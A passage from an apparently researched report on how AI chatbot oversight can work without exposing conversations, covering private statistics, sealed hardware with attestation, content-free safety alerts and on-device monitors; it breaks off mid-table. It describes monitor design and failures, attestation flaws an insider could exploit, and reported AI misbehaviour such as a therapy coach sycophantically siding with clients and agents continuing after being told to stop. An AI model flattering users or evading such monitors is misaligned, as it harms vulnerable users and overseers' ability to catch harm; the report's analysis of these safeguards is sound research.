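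The researchers asked 300 factual questions about WildChat and another 300 about SynChat, a collection of artificial conversations whose correct labels they knew. These were the shares of correct answers at ε = 1:

| Method | WildChat | SynChat |
|---|---|---|
| Urania | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| Categories fixed in advance | 35.0% | 18.7% |
| Categories discovered in the data | 45.3% | 26.0% |
| SHIP | 63.0% | 71.3% |

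Urania scored only 7.0 percent on WildChat at ε = 10 because its short cluster descriptions don't contain the numbers needed to answer the questions, not because of noise. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their answer key may have favoured their method, SHIP, because both use three levels of categories. The results are a good reason to choose SHIP for specific questions, but not for open-ended exploration.

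SHIP also had trouble with conversations that moved through many topics. Even at ε = 10, it failed to recover the longer sequences because each complete sequence was rare. A provider wanting to know how often homework help gradually turns into talk of self-harm might get a misleading answer unless it made that change its own category.

*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) keeps Urania's exploratory aim but replaces its private clustering, the part that deteriorates fastest. It finds keywords that pass a privacy threshold, asks a model to turn them into topics, and repeats this within each topic. With a smaller privacy budget, it produces broader topics instead of incoherent ones. Running it on more than a million short requests cost about $175, compared with $40 for Urania. If no keywords pass the threshold, the model invents plausible topics from general knowledge, so auditors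 should check the noisy size of each topic before treating it as a finding. The paper leaves protecting whole persons and updating the results continuously to future work.

### Whether it hides the people most at risk

Oversight is meant partly to protect people in unusual danger, but differential privacy deliberately keeps any one person from visibly affecting the published statistics. If a talking doll encourages one child to stop eating, the statistics will look the same as if it had not. A harm that occurs only among speakers of an uncommon language could go undetected for years because it affects too few people.

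This objection is weak for harms the provider already knows about. A trusted server or secure aggregation can count 100 cases in a million with an error of two or three. The limit also applies only to what the provider publishes, so a chatbot can still show a crisis line to a user who needs it. Leaving out differential privacy would not necessarily reveal the rarest cases, because Clio also discards small clusters. Annamalai and colleagues give 50 conversations as an example of the minimum cluster size.

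The objection is much stronger for harms that nobody has thought of. SHIP's model can suggest some of them without seeing a case, but it can't be relied on to suggest them all. A provider can learn of the others from outside the statistics. For example, one parent's complaint about the doll would be enough for the toymaker to add the harm to the list and count it from then on without any threshold.

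Even known harms are hard to count in small services and small groups. Suppose a therapy service with 350,000 users has 35 cases of a harm and wants to know whether the harm affects some groups more than others. If it divides users into ten groups by age and language, each group has three or four cases on average, and adding noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 to each count makes it hard to tell two cases from five. The service could combine several months of data, but it would then take longer to notice that a group was affected.

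## Sealed computers and proof of which software ran

The Google system that sorts Recorder transcripts runs its language model on hardware that Google's staff should be unable to see inside. A provider can run an entire chatbot the same way. Unlike statistical methods, this sealed processing, which engineers also call confidential computing, lets the provider answer a message without being able to read it and lets the user get evidence of which software produced the answer.

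### From locked memory to a public log

In sealed processing, the server still decrypts the user's message so that the model can work on it, but only inside a protected part of the machine. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) explains how this works on processors made by AMD:

1. The chip encrypts the memory that the sealed program uses and keeps the keys to itself. The rest of the machine, including the software its administrators control, handles only scrambled data.
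2. As the program loads, the chip measures it. The measurement is a hash, a short string of characters that changes if even one byte of the software changes.
3. The chip signs the measurement with a key that comes partly from a secret built into that one chip. Certificates trace the key back to AMD. This signed statement is an attestation. It includes a random number that the user's device has just sent, so nobody can reuse an old statement, and it vouches for a new encryption key that only the sealed program can unlock.
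4. The user's device checks the signature and the random number, and checks that the measurement appears in a public log. Only then does it encrypt the message with the new key and send it.

The log is necessary because a phone cannot determine whether a program does what the provider claims. It can only check that the provider has announced the same program to everyone. To spy on one user, a provider would have to run altered software, which would have a different measurement. The phone would not connect unless that measurement was in the log. The provider could still add it, but researchers could then ask what it was, which makes misconduct hard to hide.

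### One bedside question

Suppose a man who has drunk wine and can't sleep asks his phone whether he can take a second sleeping pill. His wife is asleep beside him. The question is too hard for the small model on the phone, so the phone turns to Private Cloud Compute, a service that Apple introduced in 2024. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the steps:

1. The phone contacts the service through a relay that another company operates. The relay hides the phone's internet address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is genuine without identifying the man.
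2. Apple's equipment offers the phone a small group of servers. It doesn't know who is asking, so it can't steer him towards a server that someone has tampered with.
3. The phone checks the servers' certificates and compares their measurements with the public log. It then encrypts the question so that only those servers can read it.
4. One of the servers decrypts the question, runs the model and returns the answer.
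5. The server deletes the question and the answer. It has no general-purpose log and no remote login, so engineers cannot look inside even during a breakdown.

Apple also tries to stop anyone from tampering with the machines. It takes high-resolution images of the components before sealing the machines, and an outside observer monitors further checks when they reach the data centre.

Outsiders may have to wait to examine the software, because Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a measurement to publish the corresponding software. A faulty version could therefore answer bedside questions for almost three months before anyone outside Apple could study it, although Apple could not remove the log entry without detection.

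Apple encourages scrutiny by paying up to $1 million to researchers who break the system, according to AppleInsider. A bounty attracts experts, but unlike a commissioned review, it does not show how many people examined the system or how thoroughly. Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2025) covers only the company's controls over how it prepares the servers for use.

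At first Apple made the chips, wrote the software and published the log. In June 2026 it extended the service to Google's data centres, using Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and a Google security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the attestation there depends on at least two unrelated manufacturers for any component that could leak user data if compromised. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

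### How Google's and Meta's systems differ

Google and Meta have built similar services but divide the trust differently:

| | Apple | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | Private Cloud Compute | Private AI Compute | Private Processing |
| Chips that run the model | Apple's, and NVIDIA's in Google's data centres | Google's | NVIDIA's |
| Who compares measurements | The user's device, with a public log | Google's servers, with an internal list | The user's device, with a log at Cloudflare |
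| What outsiders can inspect | Every production release | Hashes, with fuller inspection planned in 2025 | Programs, but not models or system prompts |

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that runs the company's Gemini models for phones and other devices. The phone trusts any server that can use a particular key. Google's internal systems make that key available only to servers whose measurements match Google's own list. Google publishes hashes of the software, but as of November 2025 it had not yet let outside experts inspect the attestations.

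Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the design and parts of the code. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review, according to Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*. They found that the timing of requests might, under particular conditions, reveal who had sent them, but rated this hard to exploit. Google replied that traffic from many users makes it difficult to match requests to senders.

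The consultants concluded that a rogue administrator should be unable to obtain users' data, but that Google itself could. For instance, it could have its central system approve altered software that sent copies of the data elsewhere. They considered this unavoidable, because the company that designs a chip can always build in a way to leak data. This matters if a court demands access, because the order would go to the company rather than to one administrator. Google discards the content when a session ends, so an order could probably expose only future conversations.

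The review excluded the AMD-based platform and the phone apps. The consultants also had no practical way to confirm Google's statement that only three programs handle users' raw data.

Meta's service handles AI requests in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. It also runs Incognito Chat, which aims to hide the user's questions and the chatbot's replies from Meta, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat*. Meta buys its sealed chips from other companies, and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, keeps the log. This separation is an advantage over Google's design because Meta would need a flaw or another company's help to break the seal.

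Meta's system deliberately lets some text out. If the model needs current information, it sends a readable search query to Meta, which passes it to a search engine. The model can send at most five queries per question, each up to 100 characters long. Meta does not attach the user's identity, and users can turn searching off. But a query that short can still reveal something private, such as "can I take two sleeping pills after a bottle of wine".

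Before the launch, the security firm Trail of Bits found 28 issues in Meta's system, including eight high-severity ones. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes one in which the server loaded a settings file after the chip had taken its measurement. A malicious employee could have used the file to add a program that copied every message to a secret server, and the attestation would still have been valid. False descriptions of the server's hardware could also have exposed its protected memory without invalidating the attestation.

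The attestations also lacked a random number from the user's phone, so an attacker who broke into one sealed machine once could have kept its attestation and keys and used them indefinitely to run a fake server. Meta fixed all three flaws. Of the 28 issues, it resolved 16 completely and four partially before launch, and chose not to fix eight minor ones. Trail of Bits expects other companies to make similar mistakes.

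### What an attestation proves

An attestation proves that a genuine chip loaded software with a particular measurement. If the measurement covers everything that can affect the system's behaviour, this amounts to proof of which program ran. The settings file in Meta's system shows what can happen when the measurement leaves something out.

An attestation proves which program ran, but not that the program is safe or that its answers are good. A chatbot that tells every user to stop taking their medication has a measurement as valid as any other. The man with the sleeping pills could receive a fatal "yes" from exactly the software that Apple published, with every privacy protection working as designed. Someone must also examine the program to confirm that it doesn't send his question elsewhere for others to read.

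Attestation is therefore most useful for verifying which system is running, one of the five jobs of oversight. An auditor could test the model behind a talking doll and record its measurement. The doll could then send a child's words only to servers with a matching measurement. If the toymaker switched to a cheaper model, the doll would stop working until someone approved the change, and nobody would need to listen to a child to discover the switch.

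### Running the audit inside the seal

An auditor and a provider often have reasons not to trust each other. The provider doesn't want to hand over its model, while the auditor doesn't want to reveal its test questions, because the provider could train the model to answer them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test in sealed hardware so that neither has to:

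1. The provider and the auditor check the sealed machine's attestation. The provider then uploads its encrypted model, and the auditor uploads its encrypted questions and scoring program.
2. The machine runs the test. It publishes the score in a public log, together with hashes of the model, the questions and the scoring program.
3. When someone later uses the service, a sealed machine loads the model and stops if its hash doesn't match the one in the log.
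4. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the question, the model and the score.

This design also helps hold a provider accountable. A user who received a harmful answer could show a regulator that it came from the audited model, even though the provider had kept no record of the conversation. The user would keep the evidence and could decide whether to reveal it. WhatsApp already lets users export their exchanges with Private Processing along with the attestations, but the exports don't include an audit score.

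The researchers built a prototype on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. It ran Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its answers. To fit the model into memory, they used a compressed copy that stored each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16. They sent 500 prompts from each of three standard tests to the sealed model, to the same compressed model on an unsealed processor, and to the full model on an unsealed graphics chip. A token is a word or part of a word:

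| | Sealed processor | Unsealed processor | Unsealed graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Sealing reduced the speed by only about 10 percent, but it doubled the cost, mainly because the sealed version needed a larger machine. Most of the slowness came from not using a graphics chip. The sealed version cost about 48 times as much per token as the graphics chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the unsealed processor with the graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that using sealed graphics chips could reduce the overhead to about five times.

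The prototype is fast and cheap enough for an audit. If clinicians tested a therapy chatbot with 1,000 scripted conversations and it wrote 500 tokens in each, the test would take about 75 hours and cost $29. But users' conversations must also run in sealed hardware, or users can't tell whether they are getting the audited model. At the prototype's speed, someone in a crisis would wait almost a minute for a 100-token reply. Real conversations therefore need sealed graphics chips of the kind Meta already uses.

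The protocol also allows a provider to test a compressed copy and serve the full model. An attestation then proves that the copy came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. The two versions' scores differed by 7.5 percentage points in the prototype's knowledge test, although part of that gap may be due to differences in how much text each could handle at once. A therapy service would do better to test the exact version it offers.

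Sealing makes the test hard to falsify, but its questions may still be unrealistic. An exact match is also awkward to maintain when software changes often. Meta updates its base software weekly, so an auditor might tie its result to the separate log entries for the model and the system prompt (the standing instructions that shape the model's behaviour).

### Proofs that do not depend on a chip

A zero-knowledge proof could show which model produced an answer without anyone having to trust a chip maker. The provider first publishes a hash that commits it to one model. With each answer, it supplies a proof that this model produced this answer to this question. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model's parameters. A provider that secretly used a cheaper model could not produce a valid proof.

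The main obstacle is the computation needed to create each proof. Schnabl and colleagues describe zkML, an existing system of this kind, as orders of magnitude slower than sealed hardware, and their own prototype was already too slow for conversation.

Zero-knowledge proofs also don't keep intimate conversations private from the provider. They hide the model from the user, but the provider runs the model and can still read the user's questions. This would not matter in an audit that used invented conversations, as long as the auditor was willing to reveal them to the provider. In such an audit, the proof could replace the attestation if someone could pay for the computation.

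Other mathematical methods could hide the question. Fully homomorphic encryption computes on scrambled data without unscrambling it. Multi-party computation divides the work among several companies so that none sees the data unless enough of them cooperate. Anderson and colleagues note that these methods work for simple tasks such as creating a digital signature, but that a modern AI answer requires millions to billions of times more computation. For now, a private conversation with a large model on a server depends on trusting hardware.

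### Whom users still have to trust

Trust starts with the chip maker, because a flaw in the chip or a stolen signing key could make every later check worthless. Meta considers its system unable to defend against collusion with its hardware suppliers. Researchers with physical access have also broken this kind of hardware. Trail of Bits points out that AMD's protection does not fully cover advanced physical attacks. AMD also does not aim to defend against some side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing.

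The companies that run the servers must deal with the threats that chip makers leave out. Meta guards its data centres and publishes a list of the chips it authorises, so a key stolen from an AMD chip somewhere else should not be enough to impersonate its service. Users therefore also have to trust whoever guards the data centres.

The log keeper could undermine the system by approving a measurement without publishing it. Phones would then accept software that researchers didn't know existed. Apple designed its log so that nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. Meta's log is a simpler list without the mathematical structure of Apple's, so its users rely more on Cloudflare's honesty.

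Few users can read the published software, so they depend on expert reviewers. These reviewers need to confirm that the code they read produces the program in the log, ideally by building it themselves and comparing the hashes. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress towards this, but that full reproducibility was still difficult.

The protection also depends on the app that checks the attestation. Apple, Google and Meta each write the software that checks their own servers, and an app that skipped the check could make the other safeguards useless. Only the person with the device gets the evidence. A nanny in a room with her employer's smart speaker has no attestation to check, even if the speaker's maker has sealed its servers perfectly.

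### Whether sealing hides harm from the provider

A harmful chatbot could easily go unnoticed in a sealed system. If Grow Therapy's AI coach had run on Apple's design, the clinicians who noticed it siding with clients would have had nothing to read.

In a 2026 talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds private infrastructure, rejected the assumption that safety requires broad access to users' data. Tetali argued that sealed hardware and attestation can support strong safety checks without making human access routine. OpenAI has an interest in this being true. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that in November the company began a pilot in which business customers use its models inside sealed hardware.

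Existing systems support part of the argument. Google passes the model's answers through safety software in sealed hardware before they reach the user. Meta's service can run models that classify what users write, and Incognito Chat has features to stop it from answering questions about harmful topics, according to Good Morning America. A similar check could detect the combination of wine and sleeping pills and show the man a poison helpline without revealing to anyone that he had asked.

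Sealing can also make a monitor more trustworthy, because researchers can inspect the sealed program to find out what it sends and to whom. Companies disagree about what information safety checks should pass on. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI is testing a narrow signal for business customers, while Anthropic requires 30 days of logs for some models.

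Outsiders can verify the privacy of Meta's checks more easily than their quality. They can inspect the programs that control what leaves the sealed machine, but not the models that classify content as harmful. Meta also disguises the traffic to its classifiers so that it can't infer their verdicts, which protects privacy but prevents Meta from learning from that traffic how often crises come up in its chatbot's conversations. A sealed system could instead release totals with random noise added. Google describes using differential privacy for this when a service needs statistics.

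Harms that develop slowly are harder to catch. In Meta's system, the phone resends the conversation history with each question, so a check can examine the whole current conversation. But the server keeps nothing afterwards, so a dependence that builds over thirty separate chats would look like thirty unrelated requests. Anonymous routing creates a similar problem for misuse, because it removes the links between accounts that Anthropic used to find the spam network.

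The provider would have to learn of an unforeseen harm from outside the sealed system, perhaps from a complaint or a chat that a user chose to share, before it could update the software to check for it. Tetali lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the unsolved challenges. Appeals are especially awkward because nobody at the company can read the conversation. If a sealed monitor suspends a novelist's account by mistake, the novelist may have to share the private chat to get the account back.

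## Monitors that send an alert without the conversation

When a monitor finds serious danger, someone outside the conversation usually needs to know, even if the monitor runs in sealed hardware. A safety signal is a short alert that gives the kind and severity of a problem without revealing the conversation. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each designed a system around such signals, after a dispute over whether a provider can safely offer its most powerful models without storing anything its customers write.

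### The dispute over zero data retention

Under zero data retention, the provider keeps no content after answering a request. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering this to most business customers for two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The two share an underlying model, but Anthropic gave Fable extra safeguards, particularly around cyberattacks and biology. Anthropic would now keep prompts and replies for both models for at least 30 days. Nothing changed for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored.

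Anthropic's reason was that some misuse is visible only across many requests, and OpenAI agreed. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. An ordinary engineer might ask either question. Both companies therefore wanted a monitor that could check earlier conversations, but they disagreed about whether the provider had to store them.

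Anthropic expected its rule to be unpopular. In a risk report that Axios quoted, it acknowledged "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. On 19 August, Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, previewed a system called Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The system is meant to let OpenAI keep offering zero retention.

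In September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had developed with more than 100 customers, including large banks. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with zero retention. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue. This gives them bargaining power that people who confide in a chatbot don't have.

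### Where the conversation stays and what leaves

The two systems are similar:

| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where content stays | The customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's | The customer's own cloud account, if it chooses this |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer, if it chooses this |
| What the monitor reads | Related interactions over time | A rolling window of traffic |
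| Who receives alerts | The customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI gets its category and severity | The customer |
| Who investigates | The customer, though OpenAI may act on the signal | The customer |
| How to appeal | The customer can choose to share content with OpenAI | The announcement describes no procedure |

Suppose a thief steals a bank employee's login and uses the bank's AI account to plan a cyberattack over six sessions. Under OpenAI's system:

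1. The bank's own storage keeps the six sessions.
2. OpenAI's software reads them together and recognises the pattern.
3. OpenAI's staff receive a signal with a category and a severity, perhaps "cyberattack, high". The bank receives the full alert.
4. The bank's security team opens the sessions and discovers the theft.
5. If OpenAI has suspended the account, the bank can share some of the sessions to show what happened.

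Anthropic's system sends the alert to the bank, whose staff handle it. Anthropic accepts that a human reviewer helps confirm real misuse and dismiss false alarms, but many customers told it that the reviewer had to be one of their own employees. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must therefore staff the alert queue. Customers choose separately whether to store the data, hold the keys and have fully automated review, so a company could use the system and still leave some of these jobs to Anthropic.

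"Zero retention" describes only what the provider keeps. In both systems somebody stores the conversations, because the monitor needs them.

The monitor also needs readable text, so a customer that holds the keys must still let the provider's software read the content and trust that it sends out only the signal. An attestation from sealed hardware could provide evidence of this, but neither company's announcement mentions one. Neither announcement gives a rate of false alarms or missed cases either. Without those figures, the announcements explain who may read a conversation but do not guarantee oversight.

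### How far the rollouts had got by late 2026

OpenAI planned to begin its rollout in September and publish a technical white paper. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted in August that the technical details were not yet public. By late November, OpenAI's developer documentation set out the requirements for the version in which customers store their own content. It referred readers to an appendix of the white paper for more about a second version, Private Retention, in which OpenAI keeps content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages and people review it only if the law requires them to.

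According to the documentation, OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for a particular model, after giving written notice, and move the customer to Private Retention. It can instead impose Safety Retention if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. The two companies therefore differ less than they appeared to in August.

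Healthcare organisations with a special agreement with OpenAI can process patient records under either arrangement. If a hospital's AI scribe ran under Safety Retention, a false alarm could lead a reviewer to read part of a patient's consultation.

Anthropic was further behind. In late November, its *Covered Models*, a list of the models under the 30-day rule, still stated that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would roll out in phases. By then the list also included Fable 5.2, released that month. The temporary zero retention covered customers' own internal business applications, and some products built on Claude could extend it to their business customers. A therapy app for the public does not obviously qualify on either basis.

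Customers who use Claude through Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, have temporary zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until 31 December 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. After that, AWS will keep all traffic for up to 30 days. AWS staff may read what classifiers flag, but AWS does not share it with Anthropic. In early November, storage in the customer's own account was still only a plan.

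### Harms that the business systems do not look for

Both systems mainly look for harm by users. Anthropic lists attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs of stolen logins. OpenAI also wants to catch a fault in the AI, agents that continue to act after a user has told them to stop. Neither announcement mentions sycophancy, dangerous medical advice or missed signs of suicidal intent. A therapy company that relied on one of these systems might therefore get no alert if its chatbot encouraged a client to stop eating.

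The same design could be used to look for harm to users, since a monitor that can connect six sessions about hacking could also connect thirty chats in which someone withdraws from their friends. The provider would have to give the monitor different instructions and choose a more suitable recipient for the alerts than a bank's security team.

Suspected child abuse images are an exception to the rule that nobody at the provider sees content. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it scans uploaded images. If its classifier flags an image, OpenAI keeps it for a person to review, even under zero retention. AWS makes a similar exception on Bedrock. There are strong reasons for this exception, and it affects few conversations, but a classifier mistake could still expose an innocent family. If a father sends a medical chatbot a photograph of a rash on his toddler's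 bottom, a stranger could end up looking at it.

### OpenAI's plan for encrypted consumer chats

Private Safety Processing is for businesses and for developers who build on OpenAI's models. It does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, and neither does zero retention. In November 2025 OpenAI had announced a different approach for consumers. The company would encrypt messages on the user's device so that nobody else, including OpenAI, could read them, and the automated checks described earlier would pass only serious risks to human reviewers.

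These two promises are compatible only if software can read the messages, either on the device before encryption or inside sealed hardware, and can release some information when it finds a critical risk. OpenAI did not explain what the reviewers would receive. Reviewers who got only a category and a severity often could not tell a novelist from someone planning an attack. If they got the conversation, the encryption would protect only the people the software had not flagged.

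OpenAI said the features were in active development and promised more details "in the very near future". Nine months later, it previewed the business system but left consumers' data settings unchanged. Its November 2026 pilot of models in sealed hardware was also for business customers.

### What clinicians found by reading at Grow Therapy

Grow Therapy's AI coach, which supports clients between sessions with their human therapists, combines automatic alerts with human reading. Two language models process each client message at the same time. One writes the coach's reply, and the other looks for suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychotic symptoms, violence by a partner and medical emergencies.

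If the second model finds a milder concern, the coach checks on the client, for instance by asking whether they feel safe at home. If the concern is serious, the system pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line and alerts the therapist, who decides whether the client can use the coach again. The alert can be brief because the therapist is allowed to open the conversation.

In ten months the coach held 352,649 conversations, and another model scored each one for qualities such as empathy and safety. Psychologists and social workers then read some of them, giving priority to those with safety alerts. They also read a larger share of the conversations that were unusually long or had low scores, and a random sample of unflagged ones.

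Scult and colleagues report that this reading revealed that the safety model was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services they didn't need, which interrupted their conversations. The team adjusted the model's thresholds, and a later evaluation found fewer needless interruptions and no loss in detecting real danger.

The other fault was that the coach tended to side with clients in their quarrels. The team traced this partly to the coach's memory of the conversation. As a conversation went on, the coach adopted more of the client's view of the other person and challenged it less. Giving the coach less of the earlier conversation made it side with clients less.

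The paper does not report how many alerts were false, how many conversations the clinicians read, or how large either improvement was. Three of its five authors work for Grow Therapy, another advises the company, and the fifth collaborates with it on research. The paper is good evidence that reading conversations can uncover such faults, but it cannot show how common they are.

The paper reports that clinicians confirmed poor quality about four times as often in conversations the scoring model had flagged as in the rest. This helps reviewers decide what to read first, but the model could still miss many poor conversations. For example, if it flagged a tenth of all conversations, that tenth would contain only about 31 percent of the poor ones.

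### Whether alerts alone would have revealed these faults

A content-free system could probably have uncovered the needless crisis alerts. Each therapist who received an alert could have pressed a button to record whether it was necessary and chosen a reason from a short list. The company would have seen only monthly totals. If "panic, no danger" had come up often, engineers would have known which threshold to adjust, and nobody except the client's own therapist would have read anything. This would have worked only if busy therapists responded and the list included panic.

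Flattery is harder to detect this way because it doesn't set off a crisis alert, and clients who feel supported have little reason to complain. But Grow Therapy's scoring model does rate sycophancy. In one invented test conversation, the coach encourages a client to drop a friend who has bipolar disorder, and the model marks the reply as unacceptable. If the company received only the average scores, it could still notice that they were poor or getting worse.

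But somebody must think of sycophancy before a model can score it, and Scult and colleagues don't say whether the rating existed before the clinicians noticed the problem. Finding the cause from scores alone might also have taken longer. Engineers could give random groups of clients coaches with different amounts of memory and compare the scores, much as Grow Therapy already compares new versions of its instructions. But they would first have to suspect that memory was the cause, whereas a clinician reading a long conversation can see the coach's attitude change.

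### What the alert itself discloses

An alert that contains very little information may still reveal the most private fact in a conversation, such as "suicide risk, high" attached to someone's name. A monitor that chooses among ten categories of danger and three levels of severity can send only thirty different alerts, so each one carries slightly less than five bits of information, about as much as a single letter of the alphabet.

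How much harm an alert does depends on who receives it. Suppose an employee tells her company's AI assistant about thoughts of self-harm, and the company uses a system like OpenAI's, extended to cover self-harm. The provider's staff would learn only the category and severity, but her employer, as the customer, would get the full alert and could open the conversation. She might well prefer that a stranger at OpenAI read it instead of her employer.

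Many of these alerts would be wrong. With the monitor in the earlier example, only about one alert in 106 was correct. The other 105 people would have a false label on their record. Withholding their conversations would protect their privacy, but it would also prevent the recipient from seeing the evidence that would clear them.

Adding noise, as differential privacy does, cannot solve this. It works for totals because one person's data barely changes a total, but an alert is useful only if it depends on one person's words. If each device randomised its alerts at ε = 1, about 27 percent of people in danger would trigger no alert, and about 27 percent of everyone else would trigger a false one.

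A provider can still limit what an alert reveals. It could show the user a crisis line and alert no one else. It could send the therapist a vaguer message, such as a request to contact the client soon, though the therapist might not treat it as urgent. Or it could send the specific label only to someone whose role already involves handling such information. Under Nissenbaum's test, a suicide alert fits the norms of therapy if it goes to the client's own therapist, but not if it goes to an employer or insurer. The provider itself could receive only monthly totals with noise added, unless it had to act on a particular account.

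### Who plays the customer at home

The business systems depend on a customer that can store data, manage keys and investigate alerts. In a home, someone else would have to do these jobs.

If a therapy company builds its app on OpenAI's models, OpenAI's customer is the company, not the patient. The company would therefore hold the conversations and the keys, and receive the full alerts. This would protect the patient's conversations from being read by anyone at OpenAI, but not by people at the therapy company, which would have to store conversations it might otherwise have deleted. The same applies to toy makers such as Bondu, whose web portal left children's chats exposed. Bondu would have been trusted to hold the chats and the keys, though some parents might reasonably trust OpenAI's security more.

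Patients could instead hold their own keys and receive their own alerts. That would be the most private arrangement, but the business systems rely on alerting someone other than the person who caused the alert. When a thief uses a bank's account, the bank receives the alert and can investigate. A home user who planned an attack would receive a warning that the monitor had detected the plan. If the risk were to the user, the alert would only be a message on their own screen. This might be enough for someone who wants help and doesn't know where to find it, but someone whose delusions the chatbot has been confirming is in a poor position to judge an alert about those delusions.

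A client's therapist, if they have one, is the best person to receive an alert. Clients know their therapist, who has professional duties to them and can judge whether an alert is serious. More than half of the roughly 25,000 therapists in Grow Therapy's network have at least one client who uses the coach, so sending alerts to therapists can work on a fairly large scale. But an alert that reaches a therapist's portal at three in the morning may go unread for hours, and Scult and colleagues don't report how quickly therapists respond. People who confide in a general chatbot often have no therapist to alert.

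A parent is the natural person to receive alerts from a four-year-old's talking doll. A parent would want to know that the doll had explained how to light a match, and could take the doll away. But suppose a fifteen-year-old tells a chatbot that her father hits her. If he holds the keys, an alert labelled "abuse" would go to him, and he could then read everything she had written. A bedroom speaker that detects violence between partners has the same problem if the violent partner owns the account. Designers therefore need to decide separately who receives each kind of alert, instead of always giving the customer's role to the account holder. Some kinds must go to someone outside the home or to nobody.

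## Monitors that run on the device

An on-device monitor runs on the user's own phone, toy or robot. It can check what an AI system hears and answers, often without an internet connection, and no outsider has to store the conversation. If its alerts should stay in the room, the monitor doesn't need a company's server to raise them. How much privacy the user gets depends on what the monitor is allowed to do when it finds something.

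### Warning, blocking, recording and reporting

Suppose a talking doll is about to explain how to light a match. Its monitor could:

- warn the child, for instance by playing a message about fetching a grown-up
- block the answer before the doll speaks it
- record on the doll itself that it blocked an answer about fire
- report the event to someone elsewhere, such as the toymaker or the police

Warnings, blocks and local records keep the information on the device. A report gives it to somebody who would not otherwise have it, and nobody can take it back if the monitor was wrong. A needless warning interrupts a child for a few seconds, but a needless report could bring a social worker to the house. The possibility of a report can also make people guarded.

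A record stored on the device becomes a report if someone else picks up the device and reads it. A record with only a date and a category reveals less than a transcript.

### Warnings that stay on the phone

Apple's Communication Safety checks photos and videos on a child's device for nudity and, since iOS 27, for gore and violence. It is on by default for under-18s. If the software detects such an image, it blurs it, warns the child and offers to help the child message a trusted adult. According to Apple, no sign of the detection leaves the device, and neither the company nor the parent gets a notification. A child under 13 who wants to see the picture must ask a parent to enter a passcode, so the parent may learn about the picture from the child.

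Children can also choose to report the sender of a nude image. The picture then goes to Apple for review, and the company may pass the report to the police. A person, not a classifier, decides whether the report leaves the device.

Apple receives nothing from ordinary detections, so it cannot use them to measure how often the software blurs a harmless beach photo or misses a harmful image. It has to rely on tests, and its description of the feature gives no error rates.

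Google's Scam Detection for Pixel phones does something similar with speech. A small Gemini model on the phone checks calls for signs of fraud, such as a supposed bank employee who urgently wants money moved. If it finds them, the phone vibrates and shows a warning, and the user decides whether to hang up. Google doesn't receive the audio. The feature is off by default. Because it also analyses the words of the caller, who never agreed to this, the phone beeps to notify them. The caller may not know what the beep means.

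### How much accuracy a small model gives up

*LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter with only 15 million parameters that reads a user's question and predicts whether a chatbot should answer it. On three phones, one of them from 2021, it took about 135 milliseconds on average and needed no connection. It caught 94 percent of harmful prompts, including some in disguised wording. Only one of the five server-based guard models in the comparison did better, though several were more than 400 times larger.

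Those test prompts were all harmful, so the 94 percent figure doesn't measure false alarms. On a separate set that was about half harmless, the filter was wrong roughly 2 percent of the time. If it wrongly flagged 2 percent of a child's harmless sentences, and the errors were independent, a conversation of 30 harmless sentences would have a 45 percent chance of at least one false alarm. That might be tolerable if the filter only showed the child a gentle warning, but not if it sent a message to the police.

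The filter also reads only the user's question, so it would miss a harmless question that gets a dangerous answer. And the server models in the comparison dated from 2024 or earlier. A test against a current one shows a wider gap. Zhang, Li and Chen (2026), in *MobileGrail*, trained a model with 2 billion parameters to check AI agents that operate phone apps for their users. Before each tap, it examines the screen and decides whether the user authorised the action. The researchers tested it on 210 tasks that went wrong, such as a payment to the wrong person, and on a harmless version of each:

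| | Compressed model on a phone | Gemini 3.8 Flash on a server |
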